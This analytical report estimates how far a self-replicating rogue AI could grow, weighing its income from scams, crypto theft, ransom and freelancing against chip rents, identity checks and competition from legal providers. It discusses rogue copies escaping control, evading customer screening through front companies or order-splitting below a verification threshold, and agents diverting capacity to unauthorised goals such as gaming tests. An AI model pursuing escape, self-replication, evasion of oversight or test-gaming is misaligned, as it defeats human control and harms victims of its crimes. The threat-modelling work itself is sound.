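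Evidence from human criminals is mixed on this argument. Ransomware gangs switch methods constantly. Many have dropped encryption and only steal data, and Coveware expects some to switch back now that fewer victims pay for silence. Ransomware payments have nevertheless stayed between $800 million and $900 million for two years, because the new methods drew on the same pool of money. Fraud, by contrast, has grown quickly. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $20.9 billion in 2025, and cryptocurrency investment fraud accounts for more than a third of the 2025 total. Some of the rise may come from more people reporting, but criminals who moved to a new kind of fraud evidently found a great deal of new money. This took them about five years and a very large workforce, which an AI could supply itself.

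## Can legitimate AI providers price it out of the market?

The rogue AI's own copies lower the price of its work by crowding the market, but legal AI companies will also push the price down, whether the rogue AI runs one copy or ten thousand. If they push it low enough, even the first copy earns less than its rent.

A client who wants a manual translated mostly cares whether the translation is good. Legitimate companies sell AI that can translate manuals, and each would rather accept a small profit than lose the job, so they undercut one another until the price is not much more than the cheapest seller's cost. A rogue AI has to match that price, and if its own costs are higher, it loses money on every manual. Switching to bookkeeping would not help, because the legitimate companies' models can do that too. A rogue AI with higher costs therefore makes no profit to fund its growth wherever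 those companies sell.

If this is right, legitimate providers' lower prices would make it hard for a rogue AI to enter most honest work. This holds only if the rogue AI's costs are higher than theirs and competition among them pushes prices down to near their own costs. It also applies only to work they are willing to do.

### What each side pays

A legal AI company has lower costs than a rogue AI in most respects. Owning an H100 costs about $1.28 an hour by the earlier estimate, while renting one costs $2.74. The company's model is probably also better. A rogue AI runs whatever model it escaped with, and unless it can pay for a large training run, it falls further behind each time a rival releases a new model.

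Reputation also matters a lot. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that only 3.6% of businesses on Ramp, a platform that manages companies' spending, use open-source or Chinese models, many of which are cheap. A rogue AI with no address or references would presumably do worse. It can't enforce a contract, so a client who refuses to pay runs no legal risk, and a client who needs a binding confidentiality agreement won't hire it. It also loses money on payments, for example when an exchange charges a fee to turn cryptocurrency into dollars.

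On the other hand, a rogue AI pays no tax and owes nothing to shareholders. It also has no safety limits, whereas a legal company uses staff time and computing power to screen requests and turns some customers away.

To see how these might add up, suppose a job takes a good model ten H100-hours, the rogue AI's older model needs fifteen to do it equally well, and one in twenty of the rogue AI's clients never pays. All the figures except the two hourly chip costs are invented.

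| Cost per job | Legal company | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | $12.80 | $41.10 |
| Staff, support and safety checks | $3.00 | none |
| Payment fees and lost accounts | included above | $1.00 |
| Clients who never pay | none | $2.22 |
| Tax on profit | $1.00 | none |
| Return to shareholders | $3.00 | none |
| Total | $19.80 | $44.32 |

The rogue AI saves $7 a job on staff, tax and shareholders, but its total cost is still more than twice the legal company's, and it can't charge as much. If clients pay an unknown seller four-fifths of the usual price, the rogue AI would break even only if the legal company charged about $55, which is 2.8 times the legal company's full cost. At the legal company's price of $19.80, each of the rogue AI's chips would bring in 94 cents an hour and cost $2.74 an hour.

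Most of the gap comes from the rent and the older model:

| Rogue AI's position | Its cost per job | Legal price at which it breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Rents chips, older model | $44 | $55 |
| Rents chips, equally good model | $30 | $37 |
| Owns chips, older model | $21 | $27 |
| Owns chips, equally good model | $15 | $18 |

Only a rogue AI with its own chips and an equally good model could survive at a price of $19.80, and the legal company could respond by giving up its profit and charging $15.80.

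Competition also makes a rogue AI's sustainable size more sensitive to its costs, because a small seller hardly affects the price in a market that large companies already supply. If its costs are slightly above the market price, its sustainable size is zero, but if they are slightly below, it can keep adding copies without saturating the market until it has a substantial share.

The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of owning chips. A company that owns an H100 could rent it out for $2.74 an hour, so while chips are scarce, it has little reason to sell AI work for less than the chip would earn in rent. If the lost rent counts as a cost, its ten chip-hours cost $27.40 and its break-even price is about $30, since the rental price already allows for tax and shareholders' returns. A rogue AI would then need to charge only 23% more with an equally good model, or 82% more with the older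 one.

The biggest AI companies also don't necessarily rent chips more cheaply than a newcomer. Anthropic's $15-billion-a-year deal works out at up to $5.70 an hour per H100-equivalent, though that price also covers part of a second site.

Older chips are probably a smaller handicap than they seem, because their rents have adjusted to keep them worth using. Nvidia advertises that its GB300 systems produce tokens (the word fragments that AI companies bill for) at a thirty-fifth of what they cost on the H100's generation. If that were true of most work, hardly anyone would still pay $2.95 an hour for an H100. Nvidia also says that the B200 produces four times as many tokens per chip as the H100's generation on one open model. At late-November prices, a B200 cost 3.2 times as much to rent as an H100, so switching to it would save a tenant only about a fifth per token.

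### How fast prices are falling

No single price covers all AI work, but the available indexes of token prices have fallen steeply. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports two of them. Silicon Data's index, a volume-weighted average of what buyers pay across many models, fell 54% from its peak of $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. Ramp's index, which tracks what businesses pay OpenAI and Anthropic, had fallen 48% from its late-February peak of $1.22.

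Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and at the time also its interim chief executive, gave a larger figure on the company's earnings call of 17 November. According to 东方财富网's *直击英伟达财报电话会 Token降价、旧芯片涨租* (2026), a Chinese report on the call, she said that token *prices* had fallen by nearly 60% since May. This is probably an update of Silicon Data's figure, which also started from a peak in May. Others have repeated Kress's figure as a fall in token *costs*. Lower prices hurt a rogue AI, whereas a fall in the cost of producing tokens would help it if it could use the same methods.

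These indexes overstate how far the price of the same work has fallen, because customers have also changed what they buy. Many have moved to cheaper models. Long sessions with AI agents also reuse a lot of stored text, which providers bill at a lower rate.

In Ramp's data, the share of usage going to the most advanced models fell from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, according to Roytburg. That shift to cheaper models alone could have lowered the average price by at most 15%, even if all the other models were free. Over roughly the same weeks, the average price that businesses paid fell by 38% for OpenAI and 22% for Anthropic. So a good part of the drop was probably due to price cuts, although some customers will also have moved between models of the same class.

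OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% after its launch. The Chinese company DeepSeek cut the price of its V4-Pro model by 75% in late May, according to Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026). Because customers are willing to use simpler models, an older model is less of a handicap for a rogue AI, but some of the deepest price cuts have been at the cheap end of the market.

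If the AI's earnings in the invented market fell by 54% while its rent and efficiency stayed the same, each of its first 1,000 chips would earn $4.60 an hour instead of $10. Its sustainable size would fall from 3,650 chips to about 1,680 with an elasticity of 1, and from 13,320 to about 2,820 with an elasticity of 2.

Kress said that some customers were renewing leases on chips of the H100's generation at up to twice the original price. Companies can pay more for chips while charging less for tokens only if they get many more tokens from each chip or accept thinner margins. A rogue AI might become more efficient by copying their technical improvements, which would let it keep up to some extent. If it couldn't copy them, its rents would rise while its income fell.

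Token prices are also only one part of the price of finished work. A designer who uses AI still charges for an afternoon of their own time, so cheaper tokens barely change the bill, and a rogue AI with no human to pay could still undercut the designer. That advantage would weaken if AI companies sold finished work themselves, because they would then compete with the rogue AI for the same jobs on the same terms. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work instead of tokens, according to Roytburg.

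A rogue AI could even benefit from low token prices by buying tokens itself. Each copy spends $1,050 a day on two servers, which would buy about a billion tokens at a dollar per million. To match that, the copy would have to process around 12,000 tokens a second, day and night. If it couldn't, the AI could shut it down and resell a legal company's output, and it would still make money wherever clients paid more than the tokens cost. But the legal company could close its account, and the AI would hold much less computing power than you would expect from its income.

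### Why prices may stay above cost

Price competition is already fierce in parts of the market. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to companies selling access to AI models, divides a model's traffic among sellers in proportion to one over the square of their price, according to Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*. A seller that halves its price gets roughly four times as much traffic. A seller with ten equally priced rivals would still get a little over 1% of the traffic if it charged 2.8 times their price.

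An unnamed industry insider told Global Times that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of the electricity needed to generate the tokens. By the earlier estimate, an H100 and its share of a data centre use about 14 cents of electricity an hour. A rogue AI that matched such prices on rented H100s with equally efficient software would recover about 5% of its rent. But a company charging those prices couldn't earn enough to replace its chips, so it would need other funding to keep selling so cheaply.

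Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, give a theoretical reason to expect prices well above electricity costs. In their model, a few companies sell AI by the token. Customers weigh each model's ability against its price, and they also have tastes of their own, so a company that raises its price loses some of them but not all. Each company has a limited number of chips, and serving one more customer becomes more expensive as the chips fill up. The price each company chooses is

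*price = base cost + k ÷ (1 − share of capacity in use) + 1 ÷ (1 − market share)*

where *k* sets how badly service suffers from crowding. The base cost is mostly electricity. The second term is a congestion premium, which is 2*k* when half of the capacity is busy, 10*k* at 90% and 100*k* at 99%. It keeps a price war from going all the way down, because a company that cut its price too far would attract customers it had no room to serve.

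The third term is the markup from having few rivals. In the model's units of price, it is 1.5 for each of three equal companies and 1.11 for each of ten. It never falls below 1, however many companies compete, because Zhang and Zhang assume that customers' tastes always differ. That assumption is reasonable for chatbots but much less so for companies selling the same open model.

Congestion would help a rogue AI less than the formula implies, because rents are also high when chips are scarce. A markup due to weak competition among providers would help it more, because the AI could charge more for its work without paying more rent.

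There is some evidence of such a markup. Anthropic has charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI all year, and Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told Roytburg that Anthropic probably has some pricing power, though its edge is shrinking. Kharazian also told Phillips that billions of dollars of business spending can move from one provider to another when a new model comes out. Providers have little room for a lasting markup when customers switch that readily.

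How long chips stay scarce depends partly on how much more AI people use as it gets cheaper. Zhang and Zhang prove that total spending can rise when the price falls, because customers start building agents that use many more tokens. According to Kress, OpenRouter processed 35 times as many tokens a week in November as it had a year earlier. But by Ramp's count, businesses' spending on tokens was flat in August and September while their usage kept rising. If nothing else had changed, flat spending at falling prices would imply an elasticity of about 1, the lower of the two values in the invented market.

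Prices could also stay high because the sellers' pricing software avoids a price war. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets all the customers. Economic theory predicts the price will fall to about cost. They first paired seven ordinary pricing algorithms with one another and with themselves. After ten million rounds, prices had settled near cost in 25 of the 28 pairings. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept the price close to the allowed maximum when it played itself.

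Whether language models kept prices high depended as much on the set-up as on the model. When they chose a new price every round after seeing the raw history, including the rival's prices, two of them could keep prices well above cost. When they set their pricing plan only every 25 rounds and worked from a summary of their own profits, prices moved down towards cost. The instructions in the second set-up didn't tell the models to coordinate on high prices, and the models didn't do so. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that language models generally drift into high prices by themselves.

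The mixed pairings are the most relevant to a rogue AI. In some of them, one model kept its price high while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers, and both prices could stay above cost. A rogue AI would benefit from being the second seller, because its costs would have to be below the high price but not below its rival's costs. But a real market has many more than two sellers, and any of them could cut the price further.

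### Markets as a check on misaligned AI

Economists have also asked whether market prices can restrain an AI that pursues its own aims. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models AI agents inside firms, not runaway AIs. The firm's owner pays for the computing capacity, and the agent decides how to split it between useful work and a task the owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The agent values both the firm's profit and its own score on the unauthorised task.

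In this model, prices discourage diversion through wages. When agents divert more capacity, firms have less useful AI for people to work with, so they want to hire fewer people and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents have more reason to do that work.

The restraint weakens if diversion is dangerous. Pinter assumes that the more capacity agents divert in total, the greater the chance of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. Suppose that chance is 10% and the disaster would destroy half of output. The expected profit from useful work then falls by 5%, while the agent's score from the unauthorised task stays the same. This makes diversion more attractive by comparison, so agents divert more, which further raises the chance of disaster. Under some conditions, the same economy can settle at either a low or a high level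 of diversion.

To gauge the likely size of these effects, Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers imply a single outcome with fairly low diversion, but their adverse scenarios imply much greater losses. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and AI models' answers about how AI agents would behave are weak evidence.

The agents in this model never pay rent and can't go broke, so the model has no sustainable size. A runaway AI would have to pay rent, so competition would constrain it more. At its sustainable size, it would need every chip for paid work, and using a tenth of them for anything else would leave it unable to cover its rent. It could divert some chips if it had large savings or a wide margin. Strong competition from legal companies would therefore limit both the size of a rogue population and the share of its computing power that it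 could use for anything besides paid work.

Pinter holds the agents' aims fixed. According to Pinter, a 2025 paper by the economists Ely and Szentes instead models AI as self-propagating software whose aims are shaped by natural selection. That model is closer to a rogue population whose copies differ from one another and keep what they earn. In the simulated server fleet, selection seemed to favour the nodes that expanded soonest. Low prices would also select against copies that used chips for anything but paid work, because they would run out of money first. After a few rounds of price cuts, the surviving copies would probably do little except earn money and copy themselves.

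Legal software spreads in a similar way. When it does a job cheaply, customers buy more of it and its makers run more copies. Legal and rogue copies compete for the same chips, so whichever kind earns more per chip can outbid the other.

### Work that legal providers refuse

Legal companies can't undercut a rogue AI on services they refuse to sell, such as running a scam or breaking into a company's network. In those markets, having no safety limits brings the rogue AI income as well as a small saving.

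Its rivals there are human criminals, who also use AI. In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial models. The centre judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack.

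So criminals can already get some of what a rogue AI might offer to sell them. When legitimate AI gets cheaper, it also gets cheaper for criminals who can get past a provider's checks or run a similar model themselves.

Criminals who sell to one another compete on price much as legal companies do. The falling price of access to hacked companies is probably an example. Theft from the public has no customers to compare prices, so thieves compete for victims, and those with the lowest costs can drive out the rest, as in phishing.

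A rogue AI wouldn't necessarily have the lowest costs. Suppose a human fraudster will work for $200 a day and spends $50 a day on AI tools. A copy of the AI on two rented servers costs $1,050 a day, so it must bring in as much as four or five such fraudsters to beat them on cost. It could probably do that in long scams, where it can hold hundreds of conversations at once. It would have more trouble in crimes where the slow part is finding a victim worth attacking or moving the money afterwards. If cheaper tools let each fraudster handle twice as many victims, the copy would have to do the work of eight or nine of today's fraudsters to keep up.

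## Which limit would be reached first, and at what size?

Income would probably limit a rogue AI's growth before the supply of chips did. At late-2026 prices, the AI would reach that limit at about 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, or at most 0.3% of the chips now running. Identity checks and cheaper legal rivals could stop it much earlier, before its first copy earns a month's rent. An AI that got past that stage would have a lot of room to grow.

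### Three sizes

The table compares populations of 1,000, 50,000 and 1 million H100s. A successful criminal gang could pay for 1,000. SpaceX is offering new tenants a cluster of about 50,000 chips, and Meta Superintelligence Labs was using about a million at the end of 2025.

The income figure, about $26 billion a year, is the sum of four pools that overlap little: cryptocurrency scams ($17 billion), cryptocurrency thefts ($3.4 billion), ransom payments ($820 million) and client spending on Upwork and Fiverr ($5.1 billion). The supply figure, 500,000 H100-equivalents, is a guess at how many a newcomer could rent.

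| | 1,000 H100s | 50,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly rent at $2.74 an hour | $24 million | $1.2 billion | $24 billion |
| Copies of a trillion-parameter model | 62 | 3,125 | 62,500 |
| Share of the four income pools needed | 0.1% | 5% | 91% |
| Share of rentable chips needed | 0.2% | 10% | 200% |
| Likely screening | Payment details, perhaps company papers | Company papers at many suppliers | Accounts, credit checks and long contracts |
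| Limit that binds | None, once the first copy pays its way | Probably income | Income and chips |

At 1,000 chips, the bill is small compared with what human criminals already make. Scam operations linked to sellers of AI tools took in $3.2 million each on average, so the income of eight would cover it. The AI's bidding would add about half a cent to the hourly rent. If it rented all 1,000 chips from one data centre, it would pass the threshold in the US export rule of November, about 760 H100s, and the data centre would have to ask who owned the customer. It could avoid this by splitting the order between two unconnected data centres.

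I am fairly sure about this size, because even if the income estimates were a hundred times too high, the AI would need only a tenth of the money available. The exception is an AI that can do only honest work, which can't keep even one copy running if its costs are above the market price.

At 50,000 chips, the AI's bidding raises the rent to about $3.04 per chip-hour and its yearly bill to $1.33 billion. That is more than all the ransom payments traced in 2025, about 8% of the money lost to cryptocurrency scams, or a quarter of what clients spend on the two freelance marketplaces. Human gangs do win shares like these in a single trade, but a quarter of all ransom payments would rent only about 8,500 chips. To rent 50,000, the AI would need a leading position in several trades or a large share of the scam money.

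Screening would be a nuisance at this size. To stay under 760 chips with each supplier, the AI would need 66 suppliers. The October survey of advertised H100 prices covered only 34, so the AI would have to show company papers to some suppliers, perhaps through a front company. If suppliers holding nine-tenths of the rentable chips refused it, the AI would need all of the remaining 50,000.

There is perhaps a two-in-three chance that the AI would reach the income limit first. It could get past that limit by taking a leading share of cryptocurrency scams. A windfall could also postpone it, since the $6.3 billion that hackers took from Binance would pay for 50,000 chips for nearly five years. If strangers can rent far fewer than 500,000 chips, the supply of chips would limit the AI first.

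The AI could not rent a million chips at any price, because that is twice the guessed size of the pool. If the pool held 1.5 million chips, the AI's bidding would triple the rent, and the bill would be $72 billion a year. If it held 5 million, ten times the guess, the bill would be about $30 billion a year, still more than all four income pools combined. Suppliers sell computing power on that scale through multi-year contracts, and they would presumably want to see accounts and a credit record.

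To pay such a bill, the AI would have to sell ordinary office work on a huge scale, competing with legal companies that pay less for their chips. It would then run into all four limits at once. It is very unlikely to reach a million chips on income from crime and freelancing, but I am less sure about an AI that could profitably do most office jobs.

### Income or chips

It also helps to start from income and work out how many chips it buys. Suppose the AI captures the same share of each pool, spends all of it on rent, and bids against other tenants with an elasticity of demand of 1. If lower prices don't raise its total income either, it ends up with this many chips:

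| Share of the four pools | Yearly income | Chips if rent stayed at $2.74 | Chips after its own bidding | Same, if rent doubles or earnings halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $263 million | 11,000 | 10,700 | 5,400 |
| 10% | $2.6 billion | 110,000 | 90,000 | 49,000 |
| 100% | $26.3 billion | 1.1 million | 343,000 | 262,000 |

With 1% or 10% of the money, income largely decides the AI's size. Its own bidding raises the rent, which reduces the number of chips it can hold by only 2% in the first row and 18% in the second. In the last row, it takes every dollar from scams, thefts, ransoms and the two marketplaces, but holds only about a third of a million chips because it has pushed the rent up to $8.75 an hour. At that point, the supply of chips is a tighter limit than income, and halving its earnings would reduce its population by only a quarter, because a smaller budget also pushes the rent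 up less.

A tenth of everything is a generous share for the AI, so 100,000 is a reasonable upper end for the range. It would be too low if the AI also broke into ordinary office work. Another $10 billion a year from that work would let it hold about 256,000 chips, or half of the guessed pool. The population would therefore stop near 100,000 unless the AI could compete with legal providers on cost, in which case it would grow until it ran short of chips.

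The AI would do worse than the table shows if its income came from customers who buy much more when prices fall. Suppose, for the second row, that the AI would still earn $2.6 billion with 110,000 chips, but that the elasticity of demand for its work is 2. It would settle at about 78,000 chips. If its rent then doubled, or its earnings halved, it would shrink to about 25,000 chips.

Doubling the rent and halving the earnings give the same figures, but they would hurt different AIs in practice. If rents rose, legal companies could earn more by renting out their chips instead of selling AI work, so the price of honest work would probably rise too. A scammer can't pass its costs on to victims in the same way. Cheaper tokens would hurt an AI that sells translations but make little difference to one that steals cryptocurrency, at least until human thieves used them to compete with it.

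Both changes are plausible. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to late November, and one index of token prices fell by more than half between May and October. An honest AI with a thin margin could lose all its copies to a change of that size. If each chip earned $4 an hour and cost $2.74, halving the earnings to $2 an hour would leave the AI unable to pay for a single copy.

### The Rogue Replication Timeline

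The most detailed published numbers come from a fictional scenario, Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025). It is a variation on AI 2027, in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, builds a series of ever more capable models. In Ånestrand's version, someone openly releases a capable model in mid-2026. People set copies loose, often giving them some cryptocurrency to start with, and about 100,000 instances are running by November 2026. By April 2027 there are about a million, most of them copies of Agent-2, a stolen OpenBrain model that does many tasks about as well as a person.

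About 70% of the November population works only to earn money, and much of what it earns goes to the people who launched it. Another 20% does cyberwarfare and starts out with government funding, so it doesn't have to break even at first. The rest have other aims, some of them destructive.

If the whole population had grown from one copy over five months, it would have doubled about every nine days. Between November and April it doubles about every 45 days. If, as before, adding a chip costs a month's rent and copies pay for their own growth, each chip must earn about $9 an hour at first and about $4 later, against a rent of $2.74. The first figure is too high if people launched thousands of copies at the start, as Ånestrand describes. The second leaves a modest profit, which an AI with a good scam might manage.

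Ånestrand calls the point where various bottlenecks make further growth difficult "saturation", and estimates that level in a separate analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast". In a comment on the scenario, Ånestrand says the rogue population can't exceed a few million instances because Agent-2 is too large. This makes chips the limit, since each copy of a large model takes up a lot of memory.

In this rough reconstruction, which may differ from Ånestrand's own, the number of chips needed depends heavily on what counts as an instance. If each instance is a separate copy of a trillion-parameter model, it needs sixteen H100s. But one copy can work on many jobs at once, and if each job counts as an instance, the population needs far fewer chips. The last column assumes 20 jobs per copy, which is an invented figure.

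| Instances | Chips, one instance per copy | Chips, 20 instances per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (November 2026) | 1.6 million | 80,000 |
| 1 million (April 2027) | 16 million | 800,000 |
| 3 million ("a few million") | 48 million | 2.4 million |

If every instance is a separate copy, even the November population would need three times as many chips as a newcomer could rent, at $38 billion a year. A smaller model would need fewer, and the first open model in the scenario may well be smaller than Agent-2. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects a world stock of 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, and three million copies would take about half of it. The projection has been close so far, as it implies about 19 million at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI counted roughly 20 million sold.

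So a maximum of a few million copies makes sense as a limit on how many the world's chips could hold, but it is much too high as an estimate of how many could earn enough to rent those chips. With 20 instances per copy, the November figure is close to what an AI earning a tenth of the four income pools could sustain, but the April figure would require more than twice the chips that all four pools could pay for.

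Identity checks don't stop the population in the scenario. Governments order cloud companies to verify their customers thoroughly, and the companies object because they make good money from rogue AIs. Many of the AIs get around the checks by hacking, by paying or deceiving people, or by using stolen social security numbers. One supplier, or a supplier's employee, notices that a customer is running Agent-2, copies the model and sells access to it instead of calling the police. This fits the earlier finding that suppliers have a financial reason to ignore rogue AIs.

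Competition matters little in the story until April 2027, when OpenBrain starts selling Agent-2. From then on, any rogue copy doing honest work would compete with a legal seller that has the same model and probably cheaper computing.

The scenario also includes governments and AI companies hunting the rogue AIs, so without the hunters its numbers should come out higher.

No rogue population was publicly known by the end of November 2026. By June, the website Rogue AI Agent Tracker (2026) had recorded no lasting survival in the wild and no agent that got new machines independently. This is weak evidence, partly because the site is anonymous and the June record predates the summer's incidents. In September, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major cases of agents getting out of their test environments. In mid-November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,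 warned that rogue agents could take over the internet, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

A few hidden copies could exist without contradicting the evidence, but a hundred thousand almost certainly could not. Rental prices alone can't rule out the larger population, because secretly renting 80,000 chips would have raised rents by about 19%, and rents rose by far more than that for other reasons. But that many copies would have to earn about $2 billion a year, more than twice what ransomware gangs take, without victims or researchers tracing the activity to an AI.

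The missed forecast is weak evidence about how fast a rogue AI would grow or where it would stop, because the event that starts the growth has not happened, at least in public. Ånestrand expected a wave of rogue AIs about six months after developers built the first model that could copy itself without human control. Either no such model has been openly released, people have been slower to turn one loose than the scenario assumed, or the copies they launched ran out of money.

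### The 2024 debate about scale

Participants in the 2024 forum discussion of Segerie's post gave looser estimates than Ånestrand, but they covered more of the limits.

The participant who declined to claim that rogue AIs could get 5% of all GPUs also expected the AIs' position to worsen as manufacturers and sellers took more care over who got newer chips. This argument assumes that governments tighten screening because they are worried about rogue AI. Nobody is worried in the scenario considered here, so the argument is much weaker.

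The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Five percent of the chips now running is about 1.75 million. Renting that many would cost $42 billion a year, or 1.6 times the four income pools combined, even if the AI's bidding didn't raise the rent.

A second participant was more interested in how a rogue AI would compare with the leading labs. To keep up with them, it would have to be extremely good at surviving on its own or at improving itself, because it would have much less computing power. A rogue AI with 90,000 chips would have about a nineteenth of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and OpenAI has presumably added more since. The gap in computing power for training would be even larger, because a population at its sustainable size needs all its chips for paid work and has none left for training.

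This argument is about relative size and doesn't set a maximum number of copies. It matters for competition, though, because a rogue AI that falls behind has to do each job with an older model, which raised its cost per job from $30 to $44 in the earlier invented example.

A third participant accepted the penalty but pointed out that it would shrink if the labs slowed down, for instance because governments had agreed that AI was becoming too dangerous. A rogue AI would be harder to track and shut down than a human project because it needs no employees. This participant guessed that powerful AIs at large would make a serious slowdown about 20% less likely to work. The second participant answered that a world able to organise a slowdown could also choke off rogue AIs, but this report assumes that nobody is hunting them.

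The effect on rents strengthens the third participant's point. If a slowdown led the five leading developers to put a tenth of the 6.1 million chips they were using at the end of 2025 on the open market, the pool there would more than double, to about 1.1 million. If everyone else spent as much on chips as before, rents would fall, and a rogue AI earning $2.6 billion a year could rent about 200,000 chips instead of 90,000 on the same income.

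The argument resumed in 2026, when another forum writer forecast that rogue agents would never hold more than 1% of the computing power used to run AI models. If half of the chips now running do that work, 1% is about 175,000 H100s, slightly above the range suggested here. The forecast assumes that the leading companies will outcompete rogue agents because they get more value out of each chip, and that owners will guard valuable chips. Critics replied that bulk discounts are irrelevant to an AI that steals its computing power. The reply was that when any usable chip can earn a good rent, its owner will notice if it is idle or busy with someone else's work. That seems right for servers that can run a large model, but less so for the many poorly managed machines that could hold a small one.

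Segerie was the least interested in the level at which growth would stop. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* doesn't identify which limit would cause the plateau it predicts. In the discussion, Segerie said only that growth might or might not level off and that the process could take an indefinite number of years. An opponent compared rogue AIs to North Korea's weapons programme, a real problem that would always be much smaller than the race between the great powers.

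Segerie's main claim was that people could not remove the AI even after it had stopped growing, because anyone could download the model again, a copy could lie dormant on a home computer, and the AI would only have to survive in one place to spread again. The four limits neither support nor undermine this claim, which is about how hard eradication would be, but they do affect what form survival could take. A copy of the weights on somebody's hard drive can last indefinitely without earning anything, but once someone starts it up on rented chips, it has to earn $1,050 a day like any other running copy.

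## Do the limits move outward over time?

The estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 chips depends on late-2026 incomes and rents, and both will change. If the sustainable size grows at a steady rate, a population that has reached it keeps growing at that rate, with no cap on its size but a cap on its share of the world's computing power.

Suppose a rogue AI can sustain 35,000 H100s at the end of 2026, or 0.1% of the 35 million chips running, and that the number running grows 2.5-fold each year. The table compares a limit that stays at 35,000 chips with one that stays at 0.1% of the total.

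| End of year | Chips running worldwide | Fixed ceiling | Its share | Rising ceiling | Its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35 million | 35,000 | 0.1% | 35,000 | 0.1% |
| 2027 | 88 million | 35,000 | 0.04% | 88,000 | 0.1% |
| 2028 | 219 million | 35,000 | 0.016% | 219,000 | 0.1% |
| 2029 | 547 million | 35,000 | 0.006% | 547,000 | 0.1% |

Under the rising ceiling, the AI goes from running about 2,200 copies of a trillion-parameter model to running about 34,000 in three years. It can then do far more damage, but it has not gained on the leading labs.

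The AI would hold slightly fewer chips than the table shows because it has to pay for its growth. If each new chip costs a month's rent up front, each existing chip must earn about 21 cents an hour after costs to fund growth of 2.5 times a year. With an elasticity of 1, that keeps the population about 7% below its ceiling.

The rising column assumes that the ceiling grows as fast as the world's stock of chips. But income probably limits an AI of this size, so new chips help it only if they lower the rent it pays or if the amount it can earn also grows.

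### How fast the supply of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew by a factor of about six in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant.

Sales figures fit that estimate. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 110% in a year. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), computation per dollar doubles roughly every two and a half years, or grows about 32% a year. Together, these figures imply that Nvidia sold about 2.8 times as much computing power as in the same quarter a year earlier.

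Nvidia now expects revenue to grow about 75% in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). By the same arithmetic, its sales of computing power would grow about 2.3 times. Nvidia has an incentive to sound confident, but it would also lose a lot of money if demand fell short, because it has raised its supply commitments to $390 billion, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

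Limited factory capacity makes much faster growth unlikely. According to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, chip production had replaced electricity as the tightest constraint by May. Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, and a new plant takes two to four years to build. Customers bought the entire output of a planned TSMC plant in Arizona before construction had begun.

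AI companies used to get round this by outbidding phone makers for the same production lines. That is getting harder because AI companies now use most of the capacity. Four chip designers took more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, was still in short supply in September, according to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026). An assessment cited by CNAS, which described packaging as "tight but easing", was therefore too hopeful.

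Forecasts disagree about how long the memory shortage will last. SK Hynix, a South Korean manufacturer, expects it to last through 2030 and has signed long-term agreements for more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity (Ganglani, 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says*). Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026 and is moving 60% to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year contracts (Joseph Chen, 2026, *Samsung*). Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts and sign contracts. Some investors instead fear a glut (Wang, 2026, *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand*), and SK Hynix's shares have lost half their value since the middle of the year.

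The industry's history supports the investors' position. CNAS describes the usual cycle, in which high prices attract investment, the new plants take years to open, and by then the industry has often built too many. Customers also order twice during a shortage to be sure of getting something, so demand looks larger than it is. More than 20 sizeable companies made memory in the 1990s, and now three do.

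Electricity is a tighter limit over five years than over one. If the chips now running draw about 40 gigawatts, computation per watt doubles every 2.7 years, and total computation keeps growing 2.5 times a year, chips would draw around 1,100 gigawatts in five years. That is nearly a third of all the electricity the world uses today. Growth will almost certainly slow before then. Money may run short sooner, since Epoch AI's *AI data centers* shows the five biggest builders' capital spending on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

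### What extra chips do for a tenant

With an elasticity of 1 for other tenants' demand, the AI's share of the rentable chips equals its share of the money that all tenants spend on them:

*chips held = rentable chips × AI's spending ÷ all tenants' spending*

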